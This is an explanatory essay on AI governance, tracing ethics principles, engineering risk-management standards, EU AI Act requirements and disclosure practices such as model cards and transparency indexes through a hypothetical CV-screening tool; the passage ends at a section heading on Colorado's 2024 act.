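# From ethics principles to engineering risk management in AI governance

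## What are the ethical, legal and engineering ways of governing AI?

AI governance consists of the rules, promises and working methods through which governments, companies and other organisations try to control how people build and use artificial intelligence. Most of these fall into three groups. Ethics principles state broad values, such as fairness or accountability. Legal requirements are duties that a state can enforce, and compliance means meeting them and being able to show it. Engineering standards are technical documents, agreed in a standards body, that set requirements or methods for a product or process.

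Suppose a software company sells a large employer a tool that screens job applications. The tool scores each CV using patterns from the employer's earlier hiring decisions and gives a recruiter a list with the highest-scoring applicants first. The recruiter rarely looks past the first fifty names, so someone with the right skills but an unusual CV may be rejected without anyone reading her application, and she will probably never find out why.

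### Who writes the rules, and whom they bind

Anyone can write ethics principles, and governments, international organisations, companies and professional associations have all done so. The principles bind only those who endorse them, and only as a promise. If an employer pledges to hire fairly, there is no agreed test of whether it has kept the pledge. Fairness might mean equal pass rates for men and women or equal accuracy for both, and these can conflict. Breaking the pledge damages the employer's reputation somewhat. A consumer-protection agency may occasionally treat a false public promise as deception, but it is then enforcing consumer law rather than the principles.

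Legislatures and regulators write legal requirements, which bind the parties they name whether or not those parties have agreed to them. The EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI, puts the duty to run a risk management system on the provider, the company that develops the system and brings it to market. The article that sets this duty does not apply it to an employer that only uses the tool, according to the *Risk management guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor. Compliance also means keeping evidence. EU institutions must reduce the risks of handling personal data and demonstrate how they did so, as the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) explains in its *Guidance for Risk Management of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2025). A company that breaks a legal requirement may face a fine, an order to withdraw its product or a lawsuit from a rejected applicant.

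Committees of specialists write engineering standards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) works closely with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which covers electrical technology. Both are federations of national standards bodies, which vote on the drafts. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), usually called Guide 51, is meant for people who draft safety standards and needed the support of at least 75 per cent of those voting. Nobody has to follow a standard unless a contract or law requires it.

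A product standard sets requirements for a product, which a laboratory can test, while a management system standard sets requirements for an organisation's processes, which an outside certifier checks. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the first international management system standard for AI. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) points out that it governs an organisation's processes but leaves the meaning of unacceptable risk to context, contract or law. The software company could therefore hold a valid certificate and still sell a tool that ranks people badly. If it neglects its processes, it may lose the certificate and any customers who insisted on one.

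The ethical, legal and engineering families overlap. Fairness is both an ethics principle and a binding principle of EU data protection law. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the European Commission requests and then cites in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows one is legally presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. Public authorities also publish guidance that they do not enforce. The EDPS warns readers not to rely on its guidance as compliance guidelines, and AESIA says its guide is not legally binding.

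### The vocabulary of risk

Engineers developed a vocabulary for machines and consumer goods and later brought it to AI. Most of the terms come from Guide 51, which is the root of many standards on product risk, according to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025).

Guide 51 defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. One hazard in the screening tool would be training data from years in which the employer hired few women. In system safety, the branch of engineering that studies machines, people and procedures together, a hazard is a state of the system that can lead to a loss. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Guide 51 divides the probability into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting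 the harm. For an applicant, these are whether the employer uses the tool for the job she wants, whether the tool misjudges her CV, and whether a recruiter catches the mistake.

Losing a job because of a faulty score does not directly injure anyone's health or damage property, so it falls outside Guide 51's definition of harm. The AI Act keeps Guide 51's formula for risk but applies it more broadly. High-risk systems face the Act's strictest requirements short of prohibition, and their providers must consider risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety.

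Protective measures seldom remove a risk completely. The risk that remains is called residual risk, and a risk acceptance criterion is a rule, set in advance, for how much of it is acceptable. Guide 51 calls the accepted level "tolerable risk", and AESIA calls it "risk appetite". A safe product in this sense still contains hazards, but it is free of risk that people are unwilling to tolerate. To avoid the everyday sense of "safe", ISO and IEC recommend writing "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet".

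Under Guide 51's definition, the level of risk that people will tolerate depends on "the current values of society", and cost and feasibility also affect it. The engineering procedure therefore requires someone to make an ethical judgement. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) draws on the regulation scholars Julia Black and Robert Baldwin to make the same point about public authorities. Any risk-based regulator must decide who is at risk and what level is tolerable, even if it does not fully acknowledge making that decision.

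### The risk-management cycle

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) divides risk management into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation, with monitoring throughout. AESIA works through the steps for a tool that helps an employer choose whom to promote. This tool closely resembles the screening tool, and the figures are easy to apply to it.

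During planning, the team defines the scope by writing down what the system is for, who will use it, how people might foreseeably misuse it and where its boundary lies. The boundary matters a great deal for the screening tool, because if the team draws it at the score, they will never consider the recruiter who reads only fifty names. The team also sets its scales and its risk acceptance criterion. AESIA grades probability from 1 to 3 and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplies them, so the highest possible risk score is 15. It sets a strict criterion of 4 for the promotion tool because the tool can affect workers' fundamental rights, whereas a film recommendation system could have a much looser one.

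Identification produces a list of what could go wrong. AESIA examines each component of the system for threats. For example, training data may over- or under-represent some group, which could lead to discrimination in promotions. The person in charge of the data may leak it, which would expose employees' personal details. A risk missed at this stage is never scored or remedied.

In the analysis, the team estimates each risk's probability and impact. AESIA assumes that nothing controls access to the training database, so it gives a leak the highest probability, 3. With an impact of 4, the leak scores 12. Discrimination scores 9, with 3 for both probability and impact. These scores are less exact than they look, and AESIA itself calls the exercise qualitative and subjective. Other teams might well rank discrimination above a leak.

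Even the rule for combining likelihood and impact is open to choice. The EDPS gives the same formula, likelihood times impact, but illustrates it with a matrix that gives impact more weight, which is a defensible choice. In the matrix, an unlikely event with very significant consequences is a very high risk, while a very likely event with very limited consequences is a medium risk. Multiplication on equal scales would give both events the same score.

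Evaluation compares the results with the criterion. In AESIA's example, the two risks score 9 and 12, both above the criterion of 4, so the provider, which develops and sells the promotion tool, must act on both risks or give up the tool.

Guide 51 says designers should first change the product to remove or reduce the hazard, then add guards, and only then rely on information for users. ISO and IEC prefer this order because protection built into the design tends to last, whereas guards fail and people ignore instructions. The AI Act has a similar order. For the screening tool, a design change might mean retraining the model on better data or removing a misleading input. A guard might be a second reader for a sample of rejected applications. A warning in the manual that scores are fallible would come last. In AESIA's example, the provider restricts access to the database by role, which lowers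 the risk score for a leak from 12 to 4. The impact of a leak is still 4, so its probability must have dropped from 3 to 1. The residual risk now equals the criterion, and AESIA allows the provider to accept it.

After monitoring the tool, the team returns to the first step. The employer may begin to use the tool for a new kind of post, or the pool of applicants may change, so a reasonable estimate may become wrong within months. The AI Act requires providers to review their risk management throughout a system's life and to evaluate risks revealed by data gathered after sale.

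### Two definitions of risk

Most standards use much the same cycle but define "risk" differently. ISO's *Risk management* (ISO 31000, 2018) offers guidelines for any organisation facing any kind of risk, and defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". In a note, it defines an effect as a deviation from the expected, which can be positive, negative or both. Guide 51 defines risk only in terms of harm, as a combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. ISO's *Risk management* page lists a third edition of ISO 31000 in draft.

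Suppose that the screening tool wrongly rejects two hundred qualified people a year, that none of them complains, and that the employer fills every post quickly and cheaply. Under ISO 31000, the employer has little to worry about in relation to those objectives, and even some benefit to record. Under a definition that starts from harm, two hundred people have been harmed (if a lost opportunity counts as harm), however well the employer has done. The choice of definition also affects which remedies count. Insurance against discrimination claims reduces the employer's risk but does nothing for the applicants, which is why Ziosi and colleagues, who write from a safety perspective, exclude risk transfer from their definition of mitigation.

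The AI Act adopts Guide 51's definition of risk almost word for word. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) compares this with the ISO 31000 definition and finds a mismatch between a law about people's health, safety and fundamental rights and standards about an organisation's broad objectives. The gap is perhaps narrower than it looks, because ISO 31000 lets organisations choose their objectives. The EDPS follows the standard's method and assumes that the objective is to handle personal data without infringing anyone's fundamental rights. The two definitions largely align under that objective, but ISO 31000 does not require organisations to choose it.

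The harm-based definition also leaves room for interpretation. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) shows that "probability", "severity" and "combination" can each be read in several ways, which can lead to different results. Probability depends on what counts as the event. If the chance that the tool unlawfully disadvantages any given applicant is one in 10,000, the risk sounds remote. But if the employer receives 50,000 applications a year and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one such case that year is above 99 per cent. Whoever assesses the risk must also choose between a cautious estimate, at the upper end of the uncertainty range, and a lenient one, at the lower end.

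### What each approach demands of the screening tool

An employer that signs a fairness pledge declares that it will treat applicants fairly and is trusted to do so. A disclosure rule requires a published document that explains what the hiring tool does, what data went into it and where it is unreliable. A bias audit compares selection rates between groups. If 30 per cent of men and 21 per cent of women are selected, the women's impact ratio is 0.7. In a hazard analysis, a team traces how the tool, the recruiter and the hiring process could together lose a good candidate. Under a legal conformity procedure, the provider must assemble a file of risk records, test results and instructions that an authority can inspect.

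The tool can meet one of these demands and fail another. If it cannot read two-column CVs, it may still reject men and women at the same rate and so pass the selection-rate test, but a hazard analysis would have a fair chance of finding the fault.

### From the late 2010s to 2026

Risk-based regulation predates AI governance. Fry traces its popularity to Britain in the 1990s, where policymakers wanted to concentrate scarce resources on serious dangers and relieve everyone else of rules. AI governance began with ethics principles instead. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted a set in 2019, and UNESCO followed in 2021. Around 2019, developers also began publishing short documents on their models' intended uses and limits.

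Binding rules came next. In 2021 the European Commission proposed the AI Act, and New York City passed a law requiring bias audits of automated hiring tools, which it began to enforce in 2023. In the doctoral thesis *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI*, Du (2025) codes policy documents from the EU, the United States, China and the engineering association IEEE, dated 2017 to 2024, and finds a growing emphasis on regulation in every region. Voluntary risk management spread at the same time. The US standards agency NIST issued a framework in January 2023, and ISO/IEC 42001 appeared that December. In the same year, some developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, began to publish their own safety frameworks. However, some lawmakers have lately gone back to disclosure.

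The EU published the AI Act in July 2024, but the standards meant to supply its technical detail were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records missed deadlines for the standards in April and August 2025. In May 2026 the EU amended the Act and postponed its rules for high-risk systems, partly because of those delays. The first harmonised standard, which covers quality management in organisations that provide AI systems, came out in October 2026. The rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products from 2 August 2028.

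## Why did AI governance begin with ethics principles, and what did they change?

AI governance began with ethics principles partly because they are quick to write. A committee can agree on a page of values within months, while the EU's AI Act took more than three years from proposal to publication. Its rules for hiring tools take effect in December 2027, more than eight years after the European Commission's expert group on AI published ethics guidelines on many of the same points.

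Several scandals also made people want a quick response. In 2016 ProPublica examined software that American courts used to predict reoffending. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the software had labelled Black people high-risk almost twice as often as white people. In 2018 the press reported that Amazon had abandoned an experimental hiring tool that marked down CVs containing the word "women's". The same year, Google employees protested against Project Maven, in which the Pentagon used AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew its contract for the project and published AI principles.

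No country had a general law on AI at the time. Data protection and anti-discrimination laws applied to some of these cases, but they were hard to use. A woman marked down by a hiring tool could in theory sue for sex discrimination, but she would first have to find out that the tool existed.

Medical ethics was a model for AI ethics principles. Medical ethicists commonly work from four principles: respect for the patient's autonomy, doing good (beneficence), avoiding harm (non-maleficence) and justice. Doctors and ethics committees weigh them case by case, for instance when a patient refuses a treatment that would help her. These principles were also a response to scandal, as Mittelstadt explains in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019). Nazi experiments on prisoners led to the Nuremberg Code of 1947. The Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left Black men with syphilis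 untreated for decades, prompted a federal statute in 1974 and the Belmont Report on research ethics in 1978.

In the Tuskegee case, Congress first passed a statute setting up the commission, which then wrote the report containing the principles. The people who drafted AI principles borrowed medicine's values but had no statute to back them. In 2018 the philosopher Luciano Floridi and colleagues found that existing AI principles largely matched the four principles of medical ethics. They added a fifth, explicability, which means that people should be able to understand how a system works and who is responsible for it. The EU expert group settled on respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability.

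### What the documents had in common

So many organisations wrote principles that researchers began to count them. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, found 84 documents, 88 per cent of them from after 2016. Private companies had written 19 and government agencies 18. The researchers sorted the contents under eleven principles. No principle appeared in every document, but five appeared in more than half. The table lists those five, with some of the different things they found under each.

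| Principle | Documents (of 84) | What different documents meant by it |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | Publishing source code; disclosing how a company uses data; explaining decisions in plain language |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | Removing bias from data; a right to appeal; wider access to AI's benefits |
| Non-maleficence | 60 | Preventing discrimination, bodily harm or loss of privacy |
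| Responsibility | 60 | Rarely defined; the responsible party might be the developer, the designer or the whole industry |
| Privacy | 47 | Often undefined; usually data protection and data security |

The counts overstate the agreement. A software company that promises to explain its screening tool's scores and a campaign group that demands the source code both count towards transparency, although the company might fight the group's demand in court. Jobin and colleagues reported disagreement over what the principles meant, why they mattered, to whom they applied and how to implement them. Some of the measures for carrying out the principles also conflict. For example, developers may need more personal data to reduce bias against a minority, which makes it harder to give people control over their data.

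Sustainability appeared in only 14 documents and solidarity in 6. Organisations in the United States and the United Kingdom had issued 34 of the 84 documents, and no African or South American country had issued any of its own. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, partly corrected this imbalance with its 2021 recommendation, which 193 countries adopted.

*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019) compared 21 prominent guidelines. Accountability, privacy and fairness each appeared in 17, and human oversight in 12. Only one discussed less visible burdens such as energy use and low-paid data labelling, and only two discussed protection for whistleblowers. Hagendorff noticed that the most common topics were those for which engineers already had, or could develop, a technical fix. For example, software can measure bias in a system that ranks people, but it can't settle whether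 a company should rank people at all.

He also wrote that none of the guidelines discussed existential threats from AI, but the Asilomar principles, which were in his sample, call for planning against existential risks.

Later surveys found much the same pattern in larger collections. *AI Ethics Guidelines* (Ienca and Vayena, 2020) reviewed 116 documents for the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, and again found no principle common to all. Ienca and Vayena were two of the three researchers behind the first survey and reused its categories, so this is weaker confirmation than it looks. *Worldwide AI Ethics* (2022) covers 200 documents.

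### Does the comparison with medicine hold?

Mittelstadt argued that this apparent consensus would change little. In his view, principles have influenced doctors because medicine has shared aims, professional norms, tested methods and ways of holding people to account. AI development lacks all four, so there is little reason to expect similar principles to have a similar effect.

Doctors share a basic aim, the patient's health, and owe patients a fiduciary duty, meaning they must put the patient's interests first. AI developers mostly work for companies that owe their main duties to shareholders. Hospitals and drug companies need money too, but Mittelstadt argues that strict regulation prevents them from sacrificing patients for it. The point about shareholders still holds. Anthropic and OpenAI are now public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against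 profit, but under Delaware law only shareholders can sue the directors for neglecting that purpose. A fiduciary duty to clients might not help much anyway, because the client for the screening tool is the employer, and a developer could serve the employer loyally while doing nothing for the applicants.

Medicine also has a long record of working out what a good doctor does. The American Medical Association's code dates from 1847 and now covers many specific situations. The ACM and the IEEE, two of the largest professional associations in computing, have much shorter and more general codes. AI developers come from many disciplines, work in large teams and rarely meet the people their systems affect. A surgeon usually learns when an operation has gone wrong, but nobody tells an engineer when a tool ranks a good applicant too low.

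Since 2019, developers have adopted some common practices, such as documenting their models and testing them for dangerous abilities, but there is still no general licence to develop AI and no agreed standard of care. So Mittelstadt's premise about norms mostly holds, but it may prove less than he wants, because American medicine already had oaths and codes during the forty-year Tuskegee study.

The premise about methods has weakened the most. To apply "fairness" to the screening tool, someone must choose a norm, perhaps that equally qualified men and women should have the same chance of reaching the recruiter, and then turn it into a requirement, such as a maximum gap on a particular set of test data. Mittelstadt points out that each choice needs its own justification, even when people agree on the principle. By 2019, researchers had tried out methods for this mainly in universities, without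 pressure to ship a product. *Ethics of AI* (Khan, Badshah and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 27 studies, most from 2020, and identified vague principles and a lack of ethical knowledge as significant obstacles to putting ethics into practice.

Developers now have many methods to choose from. NIST and ISO/IEC have published frameworks for managing AI risk, and IEEE standard 7000 gives engineers a procedure for turning values into design requirements. But Mittelstadt complained about the lack of *proven* methods, and it is much less clear that any of these reliably produces a fairer system.

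Mittelstadt was right that accountability for AI developers was weak in 2019, but he was too pessimistic about what would follow. A negligent doctor can lose her licence and be sued for malpractice, whereas a member expelled from the ACM can go on working as before. Mittelstadt thought stronger mechanisms were unlikely in the near term, but less than two years later the European Commission proposed the AI Act, which included fines for companies that break it. The Act places its duties on organisations, which fits his advice to focus less on the ethics of individual professionals and more on the ethics of businesses. There has been less progress on redress for individuals. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a proposed directive that would have made it easier for victims of AI systems to sue.

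Mittelstadt argued that principles *alone* were not enough, because they lacked the support in AI that they had in medicine. His comparison could not rule out other sources of support, and he did not claim that it could. Much of what has happened since, including the AI Act, is an attempt to add what was missing.

### An experiment with a code of ethics

In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) directly tested whether a written code changes what developers decide. Their participants were 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States, who each imagined starting work as lead developer at a fictional company. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. They told the others that it was based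 on the ACM's code of ethics, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text.

Everyone then answered the same 11 questions about what they would do in a difficult situation at work. Most of the situations came from a web forum where programmers ask for advice, and the rest came from an earlier study of business ethics. In one, a developer could either download the company's data to a personal hard drive to continue working at home or stay late at the office. Of the professionals who saw the code, 84 per cent (41 of 49) chose to stay late, as did 84 per cent (47 of 56) of those who did not see it. McNamara and colleagues found no statistically significant difference on any of the 11 questions, for students or for professionals.

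The experiment does not support Hagendorff's conclusion that the effectiveness of such codes is almost zero. With only about fifty professionals in each group, it could easily have missed a shift of ten percentage points. It measured what people said they would do after seeing a code once, and even the comparison group had just read that the company cared about ethics. Earlier experiments in other fields gave mixed results, and several found fewer unethical decisions when people had a code. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that a company will change simply by circulating its principles.

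McNamara and colleagues also found a more hopeful result. One question resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the company's software detected official tests and reduced pollution only while they lasted. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal would have built the cheating software, and the students who did not mention it were significantly more willing to do so. People may learn more from a well-known disaster than from a code of ethics, but the researchers did not choose at random who knew about the scandal, and students who follow such news may simply care more about ethics.

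Enforcing a code probably matters more than how it is worded. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results) of unethical behaviour at work. Merely having a code had no discernible effect, but codes that organisations enforced and built into their culture did.

### The charge of ethics washing

Critics of company principles often accuse the companies of "ethics washing", or publishing principles to look responsible and keep regulators away. Hagendorff argues that such guidelines give legislators the impression that industry can govern itself and that no specific laws are necessary. Mittelstadt adds that a company gives up nothing by signing a vague code and immediately improves its reputation. Google's principles are a useful test because they included an unusually clear promise not to develop AI for weapons. Google removed the promise in February 2025, and nobody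 outside the company had the power to stop it.

Public bodies have also faced the charge. In 2019 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger accused the EU expert group, of which he was a member, of ethics washing. He had worked on a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never permit. These included lethal autonomous weapons and social scoring, in which authorities rate citizens on their behaviour. He complained that pressure from industry had softened the red lines into "critical concerns" in the published guidelines.

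Defenders of principles reply that companies wrote only a minority of the documents. In the survey by Jobin and colleagues, the public and private sectors produced nearly equal shares. The legal scholar Elettra Bietti also warned in 2020 against "ethics bashing", or dismissing moral argument altogether because some companies misuse it. People need moral argument to decide what the law should be. Employees can also use principles to hold their managers to account, though the Maven protests came before Google had any. Hagendorff accepts that Google departed from purely commercial behaviour when it withdrew, but suspects that fear for its reputation played a part.

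Companies' motives are hard to prove, but principles do not seem to have held back legislation in the EU. In July 2019, three months after the expert group published its guidelines, Ursula von der Leyen promised AI legislation as part of her bid to lead the Commission. The Act that followed bans some forms of social scoring, one of Metzinger's red lines, although it does not cover military AI. The United States fits the critics' argument better, since Congress passed no comparable law in the five years after 2019. But Congress also failed to pass a general privacy law in those years, so AI principles may have had little to do with the lack of an AI law.

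Ienca and Vayena take a middle position that fits this evidence fairly well. They consider non-binding principles a useful influence on public decisions but a poor substitute for law, and they see a particular risk that companies will promote self-regulation to avoid binding rules.

### From guidelines into law

Human oversight is probably the clearest example of a principle that became law. The EU expert group converted its four principles into seven requirements, the first of which was "human agency and oversight". The group said a system could meet this requirement by letting a person intervene in every decision, monitor the system as it runs, or keep overall command, including the choice of whether to use the system at all.

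In February 2020 the Commission included human oversight in a white paper on possible rules for high-risk AI. Human oversight became Article 14 of the Commission's 2021 proposal and remained Article 14 in the final Act. Once the rules apply, the software company will have to design its screening tool so that a recruiter can oversee it effectively and overrule its scores. The Act's preamble refers to the expert group's guidelines by name.

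The guidelines were not the Act's only precedent for human oversight, since EU data protection law already gave people a right to human intervention in some fully automated decisions. The most popular principles also did not necessarily become the clearest rules. Fairness appeared in more of Hagendorff's guidelines than oversight did, yet the Act has no article on fairness and deals with it mainly through duties to examine data for bias. One likely reason is that engineers can build an override button without first agreeing on what is fair. The expert group's requirement on social and environmental well-being is left mostly to voluntary codes of conduct.

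The OECD had a less visible influence, through its definition of AI. Its principles, which forty-two countries signed up to in May 2019, defined an AI system as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. Congress copied the definition almost word for word into a statute on AI research that took effect in January 2021.

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act defined AI partly through a list of programming techniques, which critics found too broad and likely to become outdated. The OECD revised its own definition in 2023, and EU legislators replaced the list with most of the OECD's new wording. The Council of Europe used nearly the same words in its 2024 treaty on AI.

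Who has to obey a law depends on its definitions. Under the OECD's wording, an AI system infers from its input how to produce an output. The screening tool does this when it scores a CV using patterns from past hiring decisions. A filter that rejects everyone without a driving licence only follows a rule that a person wrote, so the AI Act does not cover it. Shared wording also means that a company selling the tool in several countries can expect most of their laws to treat it the same way. The OECD's principles on fairness and accountability remain voluntary, even where its definition has become law.

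### Principles for training models

The latest principles are instructions for AI models themselves. In 2022 researchers at the AI company Anthropic described a method called constitutional AI. A model drafts an answer, criticises it against a written principle, and rewrites it. The researchers then train the model on the rewritten answers. Next, a model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits the principles, and these choices serve as the reward in a further round of training. Anthropic took some of its later principles from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In 2024 OpenAI published the Model Spec, its own document on how its models should behave.

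Microsoft followed in September 2026, when Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI in practice* (2026) opened a public consultation on a draft code of conduct for the company's models. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, compared the code to a constitution for future models, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). The draft bans certain actions outright, according to Woollacott's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (2026).

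Microsoft wants humans to keep meaningful control over the development of superintelligence, AI that would far surpass human abilities, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). Its draft code of conduct, which will guide model development from 2027, is 37 pages long, whereas the Microsoft principles that Hagendorff examined in 2019 were 75 words long.

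A specification of this kind partly answers Mittelstadt's complaint about methods, because a company can use training to turn a written principle directly into behaviour, though not reliably. The developers in McNamara's experiment saw a code once and faced no consequences for ignoring it, whereas a company can reward a model many thousands of times for following its code. A detailed text also helps outsiders test a model, because it is far easier to check whether the model takes an action its code bans than whether its maker is "responsible". Accountability is still weak, because Microsoft wrote the draft, can change it and, unless a law or contract requires otherwise, decides what happens when a model breaks it.

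## What does disclosure achieve, and why do lawmakers return to it?

Outsiders can hold a company to its principles only if they know what it has built. From 2018, researchers proposed standard documents for developers to publish with their data and models. Developers don't have to agree on what is fair before filling in such a document, and a regulator can demand one without inspecting anything. Disclosure still appeals to lawmakers for these reasons. In May 2026, Colorado repealed a law that would have required companies to manage the risks of AI and replaced it with one that mostly requires them to explain their decisions.

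### Datasheets, model cards and system cards

A datasheet states why a dataset's creators made it, what it contains, how they collected and labelled it, which uses suit it and who maintains it. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the idea in 2018, borrowing it from electronics, where manufacturers supply each component with a sheet listing its characteristics and recommended use. AI developers had nothing similar. They could download a large collection of photographs or CVs without knowing who had gathered it, whom it left out or whether the people in it had consented. For the screening tool, a datasheet should reveal that the training data come from years in which the employer hired few women.

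A model card describes a trained model. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019, partly because a single accuracy figure can hide poor performance for one group. A year earlier, Joy Buolamwini and Gebru had tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The programs misclassified at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women. A model card therefore breaks results down by group. It also lists the model's intended uses, the uses to avoid, and the data it was trained and tested on.

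A system card covers a whole product, including the instructions, filters and other safeguards around the model. The same model may refuse a dangerous request in one product and answer it in another, so a card about the model alone can mislead. Meta published a system card for Instagram's feed in 2022. OpenAI's 2023 card for GPT-4 described dangerous behaviour that testers found before release and how the company tried to prevent it.

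Mitchell and colleagues had in mind model cards of one or two pages. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a catalogue of 28 recent cards, lists the one for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 28,000 words, or about two hours' reading.

### How disclosure should reduce harm

The case for disclosure depends on four steps. A company publishes information, someone reads and understands it, that person can act on it, and the company improves its product in response to that action or in anticipation of it.

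Restaurant hygiene grades offer nearly ideal conditions for disclosure to work. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a letter grade in the window, where customers can quickly read it and decide to eat elsewhere. The economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie estimated in 2003 that the grades had cut hospital admissions for food-borne illness by about a fifth. But in 2019 Daniel Ho and colleagues attributed the apparent drop to an earlier salmonella outbreak and found no evidence that the grades had improved public health.

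A job applicant is in a much worse position than a diner. Suppose the software company discloses in its model card that its screening tool is less accurate for people who have changed careers. An applicant who has done so probably doesn't know that the employer uses the tool, so she has no reason to look for the card. If she finds it anyway, she can't ask for a different tool, and she can't learn from the card whether this one scored her CV wrongly. The employer could demand a better product, but has little reason to if the tool fills its posts quickly and cheaply.

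Journalists, researchers and regulators can read disclosures on the public's behalf, and much of the case for disclosure depends on them doing so. They need enough detail to find problems, but developers decide how much to provide unless a law sets the requirement.

### What the big developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scores 13 companies that develop foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products. It is the third edition of the index, which began in 2023. A company earns a point for each of 100 indicators on which it discloses enough information. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use and effects.

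Seven companies submitted their own reports. For the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers gathered public information with help from an AI agent. Two researchers scored each item independently. They agreed 89 per cent of the time and settled disagreements by discussion. The companies could then contest their results and supply more information, which raised their scores by almost 10 points on average.

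Even so, the average was only 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The average was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, so companies seem to have become much more secretive in a year.

Part of that fall comes from changes to the test. The researchers kept only 9 of the 100 indicators unchanged and made several others stricter. For instance, they stopped giving credit for vague descriptions of a model's abilities, such as "text generation". They also added four low-scoring companies. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49. But some companies did stop disclosing information. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy used for its model, but in 2025 it did not. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74 to 30 per cent, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation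 Model Transparency Index* (2025), the research team's own summary.

Companies mostly disclose what suits their interests. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their models' abilities, which help to sell the models. Only four published tests of risks at release, which might help someone to sue. Three published evidence on how well their safeguards work. None adequately revealed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, so a reader can't tell whether a model solved a problem or had already seen the answer. Companies earned 15 per cent of the available points for disclosing the size and make-up of their training data. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage openness about data.

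The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses. This fits the four-step argument fairly well, because a business customer can read a document and buy from another company. It is less encouraging for the applicant, who isn't a customer and so can't switch.

The index itself has put some pressure on companies. In 2024 they each disclosed new information on about 17 indicators, on average. This is evidence only that the index increases disclosure. A company earns the same point for publishing alarming test results as for publishing reassuring ones, and Wan and colleagues do not measure whether the more open companies' models do less harm.

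### Reading about a system and testing it

An outsider can learn from a document what the developer claims, and a customer or consumer-protection agency can later hold the company to those claims. The document may also contain facts that no test of the finished product would reveal, such as where the training data came from. But unless someone checks the document, the reader has to take the developer's word for it.

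Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, compare four kinds of access and argue that auditors need at least "black-box" access, which lets them send the system any input and see the output, but not the code. An auditor of the screening tool could submit the same CV in a one-column layout and then in a two-column layout. If the score consistently drops, the layout is responsible. The test can reveal this fault even if the company didn't know about it or mention it in a model card. The auditor learns no trade secrets, can run the test before any employer uses the tool, and can repeat it after every update.

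Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical hypothesis test, which has parallels in legal procedure. An auditor of a CV-scoring tool might start by presuming that it treats men and women alike. She submits several hundred pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's sex, and rejects the presumption if the gap in scores is too large to be explained by chance. The choice of presumption determines who carries the burden of proof. If the law presumed instead that such tools discriminate, the company would have to supply the evidence. The threshold for "too large" determines how often the auditor will fail a fair tool or pass an unfair one.

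Black-box tests can't show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice, which may matter in court. Documents can help show both, so the two kinds of access work best together. For example, American carmakers must publish their cars' fuel economy, and the Environmental Protection Agency checks the figures. Outsiders can seldom check AI developers' figures in the same way. Only two of the 13 companies in the index published the code and prompts needed to repeat their tests of their models' abilities.

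The study of photographs relied on black-box access. Buolamwini and Gebru ran the programs themselves and published the results with the companies' names. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test later in 2018, all three companies named in the first study had cut their error rates for darker-skinned women, by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not covered, misclassified about 31 and 22 per cent of the same group. Two companies make a small comparison group, but this is some of the better evidence that publicity improves AI products. However, the publicity came from an independent test and owed little to the companies' own documents.

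### Colorado's 2024 act and its repeal

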